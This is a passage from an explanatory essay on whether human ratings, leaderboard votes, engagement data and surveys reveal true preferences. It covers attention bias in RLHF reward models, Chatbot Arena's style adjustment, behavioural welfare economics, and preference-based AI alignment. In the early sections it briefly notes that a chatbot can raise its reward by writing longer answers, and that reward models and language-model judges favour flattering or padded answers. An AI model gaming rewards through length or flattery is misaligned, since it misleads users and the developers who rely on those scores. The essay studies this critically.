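The scores therefore reflect raters' decision weights. If raters seldom check facts, the reward model will give accuracy too little weight. But low attention to accuracy doesn't explain why length gets any weight. If the true weight on length is zero, multiplying it by an attention weight still gives zero. Either raters like some length for its own sake, or they use it as a clue to qualities they haven't checked.

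Suppose a rater cares only about accuracy, with a true weight of 1. They judge an answer's accuracy by averaging what they have checked with a guess that rises by 0.6 for each unit of length. Their decision weights are then 0.5 on accuracy and 0.3 on length, so an answer that is one unit less accurate and two units longer scores 0.1 higher. The guess may be sensible if longer answers are usually more accurate. It becomes a poor guide once a developer trains a chatbot on the scores, because the chatbot can raise its score just by writing longer answers.

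Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found a pattern that fits this explanation in PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people rated answers from 21 language models. People perceived longer answers as more factual, but the density of numbers and names in an answer had almost no relation to how factual it seemed. Nobody checked the facts, so the longer answers may actually have been more factual.

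### Which features win votes

Several recent studies estimate how much each feature of a chatbot's answer affects people's votes. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) used 115,396 votes from Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. A language model scored each answer's accuracy from 0 to 10, which let them compare the effects of accuracy and style. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied 137,293 votes from a similar site run by the French government.

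Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, trained a network to find the main ways paired answers differed in seven datasets, instead of choosing the features in advance. They then had a language model describe each difference in words, and estimated its effect on people's choices after controlling for length. They left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics.

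| Study | Source of ratings | Feature of the answer | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fradkin and colleagues | Arena | Accuracy score of 10 instead of 7 | Wins 57% of the time |
| Fradkin and colleagues | Arena | One standard deviation longer | Wins 60% of the time |
| Zilinskas and colleagues | French site | One standard deviation more bold text | Wins 53% of the time |
| Chen and colleagues | PRISM | One standard deviation longer | Rated 5.6 points higher out of 100 |
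| Movva and colleagues | Arena | Headings, lists and bold text | Win rate up 19 points |
| Movva and colleagues | Arena | Refuses the request | Win rate down 31 points |
| Movva and colleagues | HH-RLHF (ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness) | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | Win rate down 14 points |
| Movva and colleagues | Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | Win rate up 8 points |
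| Movva and colleagues | PRISM | Asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | Win rate down 8 points |

An answer's length can matter as much as a moderate difference in accuracy, but large errors matter more than length. On Arena, an answer with an accuracy score of 7 beats one with a score of 3 about 73 percent of the time. The length effect isn't universal. In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines, chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940.

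The evidence on confident tone is mixed. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hosking and colleagues in which people overestimated how factual assertive answers were. But Fradkin and colleagues found that tentative and assertive wording both slightly lowered an answer's chances of being chosen, and the PRISM raters disliked definite opinions. The penalty for uncertainty in HH-RLHF is hard to interpret because the feature measuring it also covers dodging the question.

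None of these studies measured attention. The French data provide indirect evidence, since a reader sees bold text at a glance but notices varied vocabulary only by reading. An extra standard deviation of bold text raised the odds of winning by 15.8 percent when people voted after one exchange, but by only 3.1 percent when they voted after a longer conversation. The effect of varied vocabulary fell only slightly, from 16.2 to 13.7 percent. Bold text may therefore matter most to people who read quickly, but people choose whether to continue a conversation, and those who do may differ in other ways.

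A reward model can also give a feature more weight than the raters did. Bharadwaj and colleagues used a language model to rewrite answers so that they were longer, more structured, more flattering, vaguer or heavier in jargon, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. On average, people slightly disliked the exaggerated features (a correlation of −0.12 with their choices), while a reward model scored answers with them higher (+0.36). One likely cause is that when only one answer in the training data had a list or similar structure, raters picked it 65.5 percent of the time. A network can predict many choices from such a feature without learning why people made them.

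### Style control on a chatbot leaderboard

Arena ranks chatbots by fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to its votes, with one strength score for each chatbot. In 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the regression:

log odds that A beats B = β_A − β_B + γ × (difference in style).

β is a chatbot's strength and γ is the weight on style. They measured style by the length of an answer and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages, each with its own weight. They divided the difference in length by the combined length of the two answers, because 20 extra words matter more in a short answer than in a long one. Length had the largest effect. *RSI Arena* (2026) gives its published weight as 0.249, so an answer one standard deviation longer on this measure beats an equally good one about 56 percent of the time.

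Suppose chatbot A beats chatbot B in 60 percent of votes, a log odds of 0.41. If A's answers are typically one standard deviation longer than B's, length accounts for 0.25 of this. The remaining 0.16 implies that A would win 54 percent of votes if the answers were equally long. If A's answers are typically two standard deviations longer, length accounts for 0.50, which leaves −0.09, so B ranks above A after the adjustment.

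The adjustment moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most of the leading models of 2024 and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Arena has shown the adjusted ranking by default since May 2025. The French site also adjusts by default, and in July 2026 the adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

The votes can determine γ but not whether it is a distortion. Li and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a confounder is "to some extent up to our interpretation". *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes the adjusted ranking as an estimate of what people would prefer if every answer had the same style. That question is coherent, but its answer shows which chatbot is better for people only if they get no value from style. Someone who finds headings useful is like the neighbour in the flats example, whose low weight on quiet reflected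 a real preference.

Fradkin and colleagues treat the style weights as taste. In their simulations, a service that uses each user's tastes to pick the best of ten chatbots' answers beats the single best chatbot 65 percent of the time. A service that uses only the question does so 54 percent of the time. The personalized service also picks chatbots with lower average scores on a benchmark index, 63 instead of 70. Users are better off if the estimated tastes are real, but if some of them come from distorted attention, the service is partly selecting weaker answers that each user will mistake for better ones.

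The estimates for accuracy are ambiguous in the same way. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 16 percent of users give accuracy no weight. Those users may not care about it, or they may care but fail to spot mistakes. The language model that scored the answers may also have got some scores wrong.

Other corrections are less controversial. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began correcting some of its votes in May 2026 for a tendency to favour the answer on the left. An answer is no better for being on the left, so the true weight on position is zero, much as a dollar of sales tax is assumed to cost as much as any other dollar. There is no comparable argument that the true weight on length is zero.

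Zilinskas and colleagues compared the ranking of 38 chatbots on the French site with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of ability. The correlation was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting, and 0.64 after further adjusting for length and language. These results don't support the idea that adjusting for style makes the ranking reflect ability better. However, the difference between the first two figures could easily be chance, and ability isn't all that users want from an answer.

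Li and colleagues worry that length is correlated with aspects of quality they didn't measure. Step-by-step reasoning, for instance, can make an answer both longer and better, and the regression would then attribute the effect of better reasoning to length. They hope to run randomized trials of style, which could show how much style changes votes, but someone would still have to decide whether it should.

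### Surveys that shift the weights

Surveys seem to avoid the problem, because researchers can choose which attributes people see. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between two profiles, such as candidates described by age, gender and tax policy. The researchers assign the attributes at random, so they can measure an attribute's effect by how much a candidate's support changes, on average, when that attribute changes.

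*Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (Fu and Li, 2025) models how the list of attributes in a survey changes these effects. The attributes' weights add up to one, and attributes missing from the survey get a weight of zero. Suppose that in a real election gender and age each have a weight of 0.1, and everything else has the remaining 0.8. If a survey shows only gender and age, each gets a weight of 0.5, so the survey exaggerates both effects by a factor of 1/(0.1 + 0.1) = 5.

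This exaggeration wouldn't affect the ratio of the two weights. But Fu and Li also use the salience model of Bordalo and colleagues, in which an attribute gets more weight when the two profiles differ sharply on it. Changing one attribute can then change the weights on the others, and the estimated effect of an attribute can reverse.

They tested this on 1,200 Americans, who saw between two and ten attributes of each candidate. The effect of gender on the chance of being chosen was 0.15 with two attributes, 0.10 with four, 0.03 with six, −0.08 with eight and −0.02 with ten. In a second experiment, which allowed only small differences between candidates on attributes such as age, the effect stayed positive but varied irregularly between 0.10 and 0.45.

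The decline fits an earlier collection of 67 experiments, in which gender also mattered less when people saw more attributes. The change of sign is less convincing, since each group had only about 240 people. These results could also arise without any distortion. People who know only a candidate's age and gender may use gender to guess the candidate's politics, which they no longer need to do once the survey states a tax policy.

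Fu and Li recommend listing the attributes that people consider in real life, with realistic values. This is good advice for predicting real choices, but using it to recover true weights assumes that real-life attention is undistorted. For example, a survey that reproduced a Sunday viewing, with no mention of traffic, would also reproduce the viewer's neglect of quiet.

Researchers can also ask people directly how much each attribute matters to them. The PRISM participants rated the importance of seven attributes before they rated any answers, and gave factuality an average of 89 out of 100. Length wasn't one of the seven, but of all the features Chen and colleagues measured, it was the most strongly associated with participants' ratings of answers. People who said they cared more about an attribute did not reliably reward the text features meant to capture it. Their stated priorities still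 carried some information, because they favoured chatbots that other participants perceived as strong on that attribute.

People who asked for shorter answers in some conversations gave length less weight in others. A developer who wants to know whether users value long answers would learn more from such requests than from a general question about helpfulness.

### Clicks and time spent

Social media companies mostly learn from engagement, which includes clicks, replies and time spent. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan showed in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) why this can mislead even a company that wants only to make its users happy. In their model, a user has an impulsive side, which takes the next post whenever it is tempting, and a deliberate side, which weighs the post's value against other uses of the time. The company sees only how long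 the user stays.

A simplified example shows the difficulty. Suppose the first 5 posts in a visit are worth 3 each to the user, later posts are worth nothing, and reading any post uses time worth 1. The user would like to stop after 5 posts, with a net gain of 10. But after the fifth post and each later one, they impulsively read another with probability p, so they read p/(1 − p) extra posts on average.

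| Feed | Useful posts | p | Average posts read | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| More tempting | 5 | 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| More useful | 13 | 0.5 | 14 | 25 |

The two changes raise engagement equally, but one nearly wipes out the user's gain and the other almost triples it. If p rises above about 0.91 in the feed with 5 useful posts, the visit does more harm than good, and a user who realizes this will quit, so engagement can rise steadily and then collapse.

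Field evidence also shows a gap between engagement and stated preference. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) reports that young adults said they preferred high-quality news sources but engaged with them no more than with other sources. The feeds they curated for themselves were less similar to the engagement-maximizing feed than random feeds were. These findings don't establish which measure is right. People may overstate their taste for serious news, and curating a feed may draw their attention to quality that they would ignore while scrolling.

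In June 2026, the chatbot-ranking service Arena began to rank AI agents partly by behavioural signals such as file downloads, retries and signs of disapproval. One of its scores originally measured whether an agent fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so agents that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit, and an agent that made none earned no credit. Arena changed the formula in September. It could recognize this error because everyone agrees that needing fewer corrections is better, whereas people do not agree on whether a long visit to a social media site is a good sign.

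### What the remedies assume

Every way of correcting these data relies on a normative assumption. Adjusting for style by regression requires assuming that the analyst knows which features shouldn't count, and that no unmeasured aspect of quality is correlated with them. Arena doesn't apply this correction everywhere. In August 2025, it returned to the unadjusted ranking as the default for search, because style had different effects there.

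Developers can also change the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs in which the answer with an exaggerated feature was labelled as worse. This cut reward models' disagreement with the majority of human judges from 39.4 to 32.5 percent. The method assumes that the paired answers differ only in the chosen feature and that less of it is better. The lower disagreement shows only that the models' scores moved closer to people's choices, which may themselves be distorted.

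Movva and colleagues relabelled Arena votes in which users had preferred harmful answers to refusals, and reported a 37 percent gain on a safety benchmark with no loss of overall performance. A developer may have excellent reasons to do this, but it overrides what users wanted on the grounds that some requests deserve a refusal, without checking whether those users had misjudged their own interests.

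A rubric is a list of criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, that a person or a language model scores separately. The developer then combines the scores with fixed weights, so a rater who neglects accuracy can't lower its weight. This method assumes that the list is complete, the weights are right and each score measures only its own criterion. The last assumption is doubtful if longer answers seem more factual, because length can then affect the accuracy score. Using a language model to score the answers may add errors. The models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested preferred the more flattering answer about 75 to 85 percent of the time, while people preferred it about half the time.

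Asking raters to reflect assumes that their judgements after reflection are closer to their true weights. But in Conlon's experiment with coins and boxes, reminders about one attribute made people overvalue it. Similarly, telling raters to check the facts could lead them to penalise a trivial error too heavily in an otherwise excellent answer. To compare accuracy with clarity, a developer could adapt Conlon's remedy and measure how much raters value each attribute when reminded of it. This comparison assumes that the two reminders are equally strong.

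How people reflect also seems to matter. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) describes an experiment that built feeds from interviews about what people wanted to see. Participants preferred the new feed 48 percent of the time and a baseline feed 29 percent of the time. Among people who instead described their wishes through a structured manual process, the figures were 33 and 28 percent. The interviews may have uncovered wishes that the manual process missed, or people may have been looking for whatever they had just said they wanted.

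A feed ranked by people's stated values can still be shaped by engagement. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) used a survey of each participant's values to reorder posts from their engagement-based Twitter feed. Posts which that feed had left out could not appear, however well they matched the participant's values.

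## Whether there is a true utility function to recover

Correcting a choice for distorted attention makes sense only if the person has undistorted values to recover. In the flats example, the Sunday viewer's true weight of 1 on quiet was an assumption. The economist Robert Sugden and two co-authors argue that a real person may have no such weight.

### The inner rational agent

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticize a common way of measuring welfare. An economist notices that someone's choices depend on something irrelevant, such as how prominently a shop displays a product, and treats some of those choices as mistakes. The economist then works out what the person would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. The economist takes these hypothetical choices to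 show the person's "latent" preferences, and measures welfare by how well those preferences are satisfied. The paper's examples of this approach include the salience model of Bordalo and colleagues.

The method works only if the latent preferences don't depend on context. It therefore assumes that everyone has some capacity to reason their way to a complete and stable ranking of the options, even if they seldom use it. Infante and colleagues call this capacity the inner rational agent. In this model, ordinary psychology is a shell around the agent that gives it faulty information and carries out its decisions badly. Economists don't believe this literally, but they calculate welfare as if it were true.

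Psychologists have described the shell in detail but not the agent inside it. The nearest candidate is the slow, deliberate thinking that Daniel Kahneman calls System 2, as opposed to the fast, automatic System 1. But System 2 evolved later, and Infante and colleagues see no reason to expect it can rank everything on its own. It may mainly serve to help when System 1 runs into difficulty.

The test case is Joe, who takes cake when the cafeteria displays cake at the front of the counter and fruit when it displays fruit there. Attention explains this well enough, because Joe notices what is in front of him and gives its good points more weight. Calling one of his choices correct and the other an error adds nothing to the explanation.

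To find Joe's latent preference, Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly what fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. He also knows that a dish's position is no reason to value it more. But he may still be unable to work out how much pleasure a given gain in health is worth. If so, he feels drawn to whichever dish is in front, as Joe does, and breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it. His choices then don't reveal a latent preference of Joe's.

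One objection is that others could exploit a person without a stable ranking. If Joe will pay 10 cents to swap his dish for the one in front, a cafeteria that keeps rearranging the counter can charge him repeatedly. But SuperReasoner could prevent this by never swapping, which requires no ranking. He could also make up a ranking and stick to it, though that would tell us little about what Joe wanted all along.

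The argument has less force when there is an outside standard for judging choices. Infante and colleagues accept that people make a mistake when they pay more than they need to for identical electricity. The studies of sales tax and drug insurance have a similar standard, but there is none for how much a person values fruit relative to cake.

The argument also allows for values that are stable but imprecise. Suppose the Sunday viewer, after careful thought, would reject any weight on quiet below 0.6 or above 0.9 but could not narrow the range further. More data would not narrow it either, although it looks like the range for a partially identified weight. With a weight of 1 on rent, flat B is better if the weight on quiet is above 0.75. If the viewer has an exact weight in the range, choosing one of the two flats would be a mistake, but a viewer who has only the range could choose either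 flat without making a mistake.

### Whether latent preferences explain anything

Sugden (2015), in *Looking for a psychology for the inner rational agent*, searches for latent preferences in theories of how attention affects choice. In the salience model, with δ at ½, the wine drinker gives quality half as much weight as price in the shop and twice as much in the restaurant. Bordalo and colleagues call the drinker rational when the two weights are equal. But the model would predict the same purchases if the shop's ratio were rational and the restaurant quadrupled it, or if the restaurant's ratio were rational and the shop cut it to a quarter.

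This is another form of the earlier proof that choices reveal only the product of true weight and attention. Sugden also concludes that the true weight serves no explanatory purpose.

Bordalo and colleagues propose a way to observe the rational weights. When a shopper considers a wine on its own, quality and price are equally salient, so the most the shopper will pay reveals the undistorted trade-off. Sugden replies that this just defines the right amount of attention as the amount people give in that situation. Such valuations are also easy to influence. If an experimenter first asks people whether they would pay a particular price, the most they then say they would pay moves towards that price.

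Sugden's criticism is harder to apply to the focusing model. Each attribute's range in that model is in units of utility, so the true weights help determine how much attention each attribute gets and can affect predictions. But that depends on every attribute having the same attention function, which a sceptic could reject.

Equal attention to every attribute is not a neutral standard either, because someone has to decide what counts as one attribute. Sugden asks whether a snack's effect on body weight counts as one attribute or as two, health and slimness. If it counts as two, equal attention gives it twice as much influence.

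Decision field theory, which Busemeyer and Townsend proposed in 1993, has more psychological detail but the same difficulty. In this theory, a person's attention moves between possible events, and each event pushes them towards one option until they reach a threshold and choose. In Sugden's example, Jane is deciding whether to buy or rent a house. If she spends 60 percent of her time thinking about rising house prices and 40 percent about falling ones, she tends to choose as if prices had a 60 percent chance of rising. The theory may predict her choice very well, but the time she spent on each thought doesn't make the choice correct.

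So theories of choice may be the wrong place to look for true weights. Defenders of true preferences have appealed to people's reflection on their choices and to their experience of the results.

### What people endorse on reflection

The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 2016 that economists can identify some latent preferences without assuming an inner agent. For example, if Joe cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, it seems safe to say that he really prefers fruit.

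Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) reply in *‘On the Econ within’* by supposing that Joe also values small pleasures and thinks that people can be too rigid about their resolutions. When he looks at his waistline in the mirror, he regrets the cake. But if he had come to the cafeteria with too little money for cake, he would have regretted having to eat fruit. If someone asks Joe which of these moments best represents his true self, his answer may depend on where he is at the time.

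In *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, Hausman (2022) now agrees that the usual defence of nudges, which steer people without restricting their options, relies on an inner rational agent. He still counts a choice as a mistake when it rests on a false belief. In *Hamlet*, for example, Gertrude drinks wine without knowing that it is poisoned, and correcting her belief is enough to show the error.

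For people like Joe, Hausman proposes using rules of thumb about what is good for most people. For example, fruit is healthier than chocolate mousse, health is good, and mousse has no generally important advantage over fruit. A cafeteria can therefore display fruit at the front without knowing any customer's true preferences, and anyone who wants mousse can still take it.

This means an observer needs to know less. A letting agent could point out traffic noise to every renter because most people sleep better on quiet streets, without estimating anyone's weight on quiet. But the agent can't tell from this rule of thumb whether 4 units of quiet are worth more to this renter than 3 units of rent, so the rule doesn't support recommending flat B.

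People sometimes settle a conflict between their own preferences by reflecting on it. Leonard Savage found that he preferred $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 percent chance of $500,000 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10 percent chance of $2,500,000 to an 11 percent chance of $500,000. Together, these preferences violate expected utility theory, whose rules Savage accepted.

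Savage then pictured both choices as draws from 100 numbered tickets. In each choice, 89 tickets pay the same whichever gamble he takes. On the other 11, both choices are between $500,000 for certain and a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. He preferred the certain money, so he reversed his second preference and felt he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues do not object, but they see no reason to think this was the only correct way to resolve the conflict. Reversing the first preference would have been just as consistent.

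The same is true of the flats, since a renter who gives quiet a weight of ½ is as consistent as one who gives it a weight of 1. Better information may not settle which weight is right either, because a renter can know exactly how loud a street is and still be unsure how much the noise matters. This may be a problem for the view that welfare consists in satisfying informed preferences, which *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* defends against objections.

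Researchers can test whether reflection leads to the same answer in different settings. They could list both rent and noise for a renter and ask for a considered judgement on a quiet Sunday, then again in Tuesday's traffic. If the judgements agreed, an adviser would have a good reason to use them, whatever mental process produced them. Infante and colleagues show that people's judgements might differ between settings, but not how often.

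### How life turns out to feel

Another possible standard is "experienced utility", which is how good or bad an outcome feels while a person lives through it. Kahneman and others contrast it with the "decision utility" that governs choice. On this view, quiet has a true weight because noise changes how good life in a flat feels by some amount, whether or not the renter has a hidden ranking of flats.

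In *Does Living in California Make People Happy?* (1998), David Schkade and Kahneman showed that predicted satisfaction can differ from reported satisfaction. They asked students in the Midwest and southern California to rate either their own satisfaction with life or that of a similar student in one of the two regions. Students in both regions were equally satisfied with their own lives, but those rating someone else expected Californians to be more satisfied. Satisfaction with the climate and with cultural opportunities accounted for the predicted difference. The students also rated climate as more important for people in the other region than for those in their own.

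A similar study of tenants could compare how people feel in noisy and quiet flats, though it would have to allow for differences between the people who choose each kind. It would also partly answer Sugden's question about the right amount of attention by taking it to be the amount tenants give to noise while living with it. If tenants stop hearing the traffic after a month, quiet has a lower true weight than if it wakes them every night. The true weight would then still depend on attention in daily life, though no longer on attention at the viewing.

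Infante and colleagues warn that most data on happiness come from people's own judgements, which also depend on what people are thinking about. Asking tenants how they feel at many random moments would help, because they would not have to judge their lives as a whole. But some people want things for reasons other than how they feel. A composer may want quiet to finish a symphony even if the work makes them miserable, and an observer who measured only feelings would underestimate how much they value quiet.

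### Ranking options by choices alone

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, define welfare in terms of choice rather than hidden preferences or measured feelings. They describe each choice by its menu and its "ancillary conditions", features such as the order of a list that may affect the choice but that a planner treats as irrelevant to welfare. An option x is unambiguously better than y if, in the situations the analyst includes, the person never chooses y when x is available.

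With logit noise, people choose each option some of the time, so the rule could never rank any options for them. Suppose instead that the renter chooses without noise and the analyst treats the day of the viewing as an ancillary condition. As before, rent has a decision weight of 1 on both days, and quiet has a weight of ½ on Sunday and 1 on Tuesday. The table compares flat A, which scores 3 on both days, with three flats that offer only quiet.

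| Quiet in the other flat | Score on Sunday | Score on Tuesday | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 1 | 2 | A is better |
| 4 units (flat B) | 2 | 4 | No ranking |
| 7 units | 3.5 | 7 | The other flat is better |

The rule gives no ranking for any flat with between 3 and 6 units of quiet. It doesn't assume that the renter has a true weight, so the missing ranking doesn't mean that the observer has failed to find one. Bernheim and Rangel prove that the rule never ranks options in a circle. They also prove that any other rule makes fewer distinctions if it never ranks an option on a menu above one the person would choose from that menu.

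The rule can still give bad advice if people have true weights and attention distorts them in the same direction in every choice. A renter who neglects quiet on both days may take A both times. Under the rule, A is then unambiguously better, even if B is better by the renter's true weights. The rule also fails when people overlook options, as in the earlier website listings example.

Bernheim and Rangel therefore let the analyst exclude choices in which the person misunderstood the available options, perhaps because of faulty attention, memory or forecasting. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the road. Evidence of a misunderstanding can come from tests of what people knew, or from psychology and neuroscience.

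If the renter viewing on Sunday thought the street was always quiet, the analyst can exclude Sunday's choice, and Tuesday's choice then ranks B above A. But the renter may have known about the traffic and thought about it less. In that case they understood both options, and it's much less clear that the analyst can exclude Sunday's choice. Someone else might want to exclude Tuesday's choice, on the grounds that a passing lorry had upset the renter.

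The renter could choose which day's decision should count, but Bernheim and Rangel point out that the renter would also make that choice under some condition. Giving it priority needs its own justification, and if that justification is a further choice, the further choice needs one too, and so on without end. Following the most common choice doesn't work well either, since people may think most clearly under a rare condition.

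### Assuming a model of the distortion

*Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2012) assumes that a person has underlying preferences, and that their rankings vary between situations because some cognitive process distorts those preferences. The observer specifies the process and looks for preferences that the process could have turned into the observed rankings. *Welfare economics and bounded rationality* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2014) argues for such "model-based" approaches over "model-less" ones such as Bernheim and Rangel's, while acknowledging some problems.

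Suppose the observer assumes that attention to rent is always complete and that attention to quiet can fall below its proper level but never exceed it. The true weight on quiet is then at least Tuesday's decision weight of 1, so B is better. Bernheim and Rangel's rule can't rank the flats from the same two choices. If the observer instead assumes that attention to quiet can be anywhere from half to twice its proper level, the true weight lies between ½ and 1, and the model can't rank the flats either.

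Suppose there are roadworks outside during a third viewing, and quiet gets a decision weight of 1.5. This new observation makes Bernheim and Rangel's rule less informative, because the rule now gives no ranking for flats with between 2 and 6 units of quiet. But the model in which attention never exceeds its proper level becomes more informative, since it now implies a true weight of at least 1.5.

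If the true weight is 1 and the roadworks made the renter overreact, the model is wrong. It would recommend a flat with 2.5 units of quiet over flat A, even though the renter values that flat at 2.5 and A at 3. The choice-based rule would leave the two flats unranked. An observer with good independent evidence about attention should probably prefer the model, since it can correct a constant bias that the choice-based rule would leave uncorrected. Without such evidence, the choice-based rule seems safer because it leaves such pairs unranked.

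*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* attributes the disagreement between approaches like these to the different principles they use to link behaviour to welfare. Some assume that what is good for a person doesn't depend on context, while others start from consumer sovereignty.

Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest use for models, which they call "regularisation". A doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient may have only a few inconsistent survey answers to go on. The doctor can fit a consistent utility function to those answers because the decision requires one, without claiming to have discovered what the patient wanted all along. The result depends partly on the doctor's choice of model, so calling it the patient's own judgement would be misleading.

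Sugden proposes valuing people's opportunities to choose, whether or not their preferences are coherent. An agent who followed this proposal would offer the renter both flats and would not need to estimate any weights. But a website that lists the flats still has to put one first, and the proposal gives little guidance about which one if the order affects what people choose.

### Preferences as a target for AI

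Designers of AI systems face the same choice of standard. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton criticize the widespread assumption that an AI system should satisfy human preferences. They argue that a ranking of outcomes leaves out much of what people mean by values such as kindness or honesty. A rater might give two answers the same score, one for being tactful and the other for being frank, and the score would not record those reasons.

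They also argue that some values may have no common scale, which is similar to SuperReasoner's problem with health and pleasure. A utility function has to put a number on every trade-off, so a reward model will learn an exchange rate between tact and frankness even if the raters have none. They do not accept that a rational agent must maximize expected utility, and they point out that expected utility theory does not specify which preferences are acceptable.

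Zhi-Xuan and co-authors propose that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social roles, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. A general-purpose assistant, for instance, would follow the standards for assistants instead of maximizing an estimate of its user's utility. Developers would have to find out which standards people could agree on and how those standards apply to a given request. Ratings could still provide evidence about both questions, but a rater's decision weights would no longer define the goal.

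This makes it less important to separate each user's true weights from the effects of attention, but distorted attention could still affect the negotiations. People who had just read about a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice might demand much more caution than they would a month later. Standards also leave trade-offs open. If an assistant must be both accurate and brief, its developers still have to decide how much detail it should leave out, and they would probably base that decision on users' choices.
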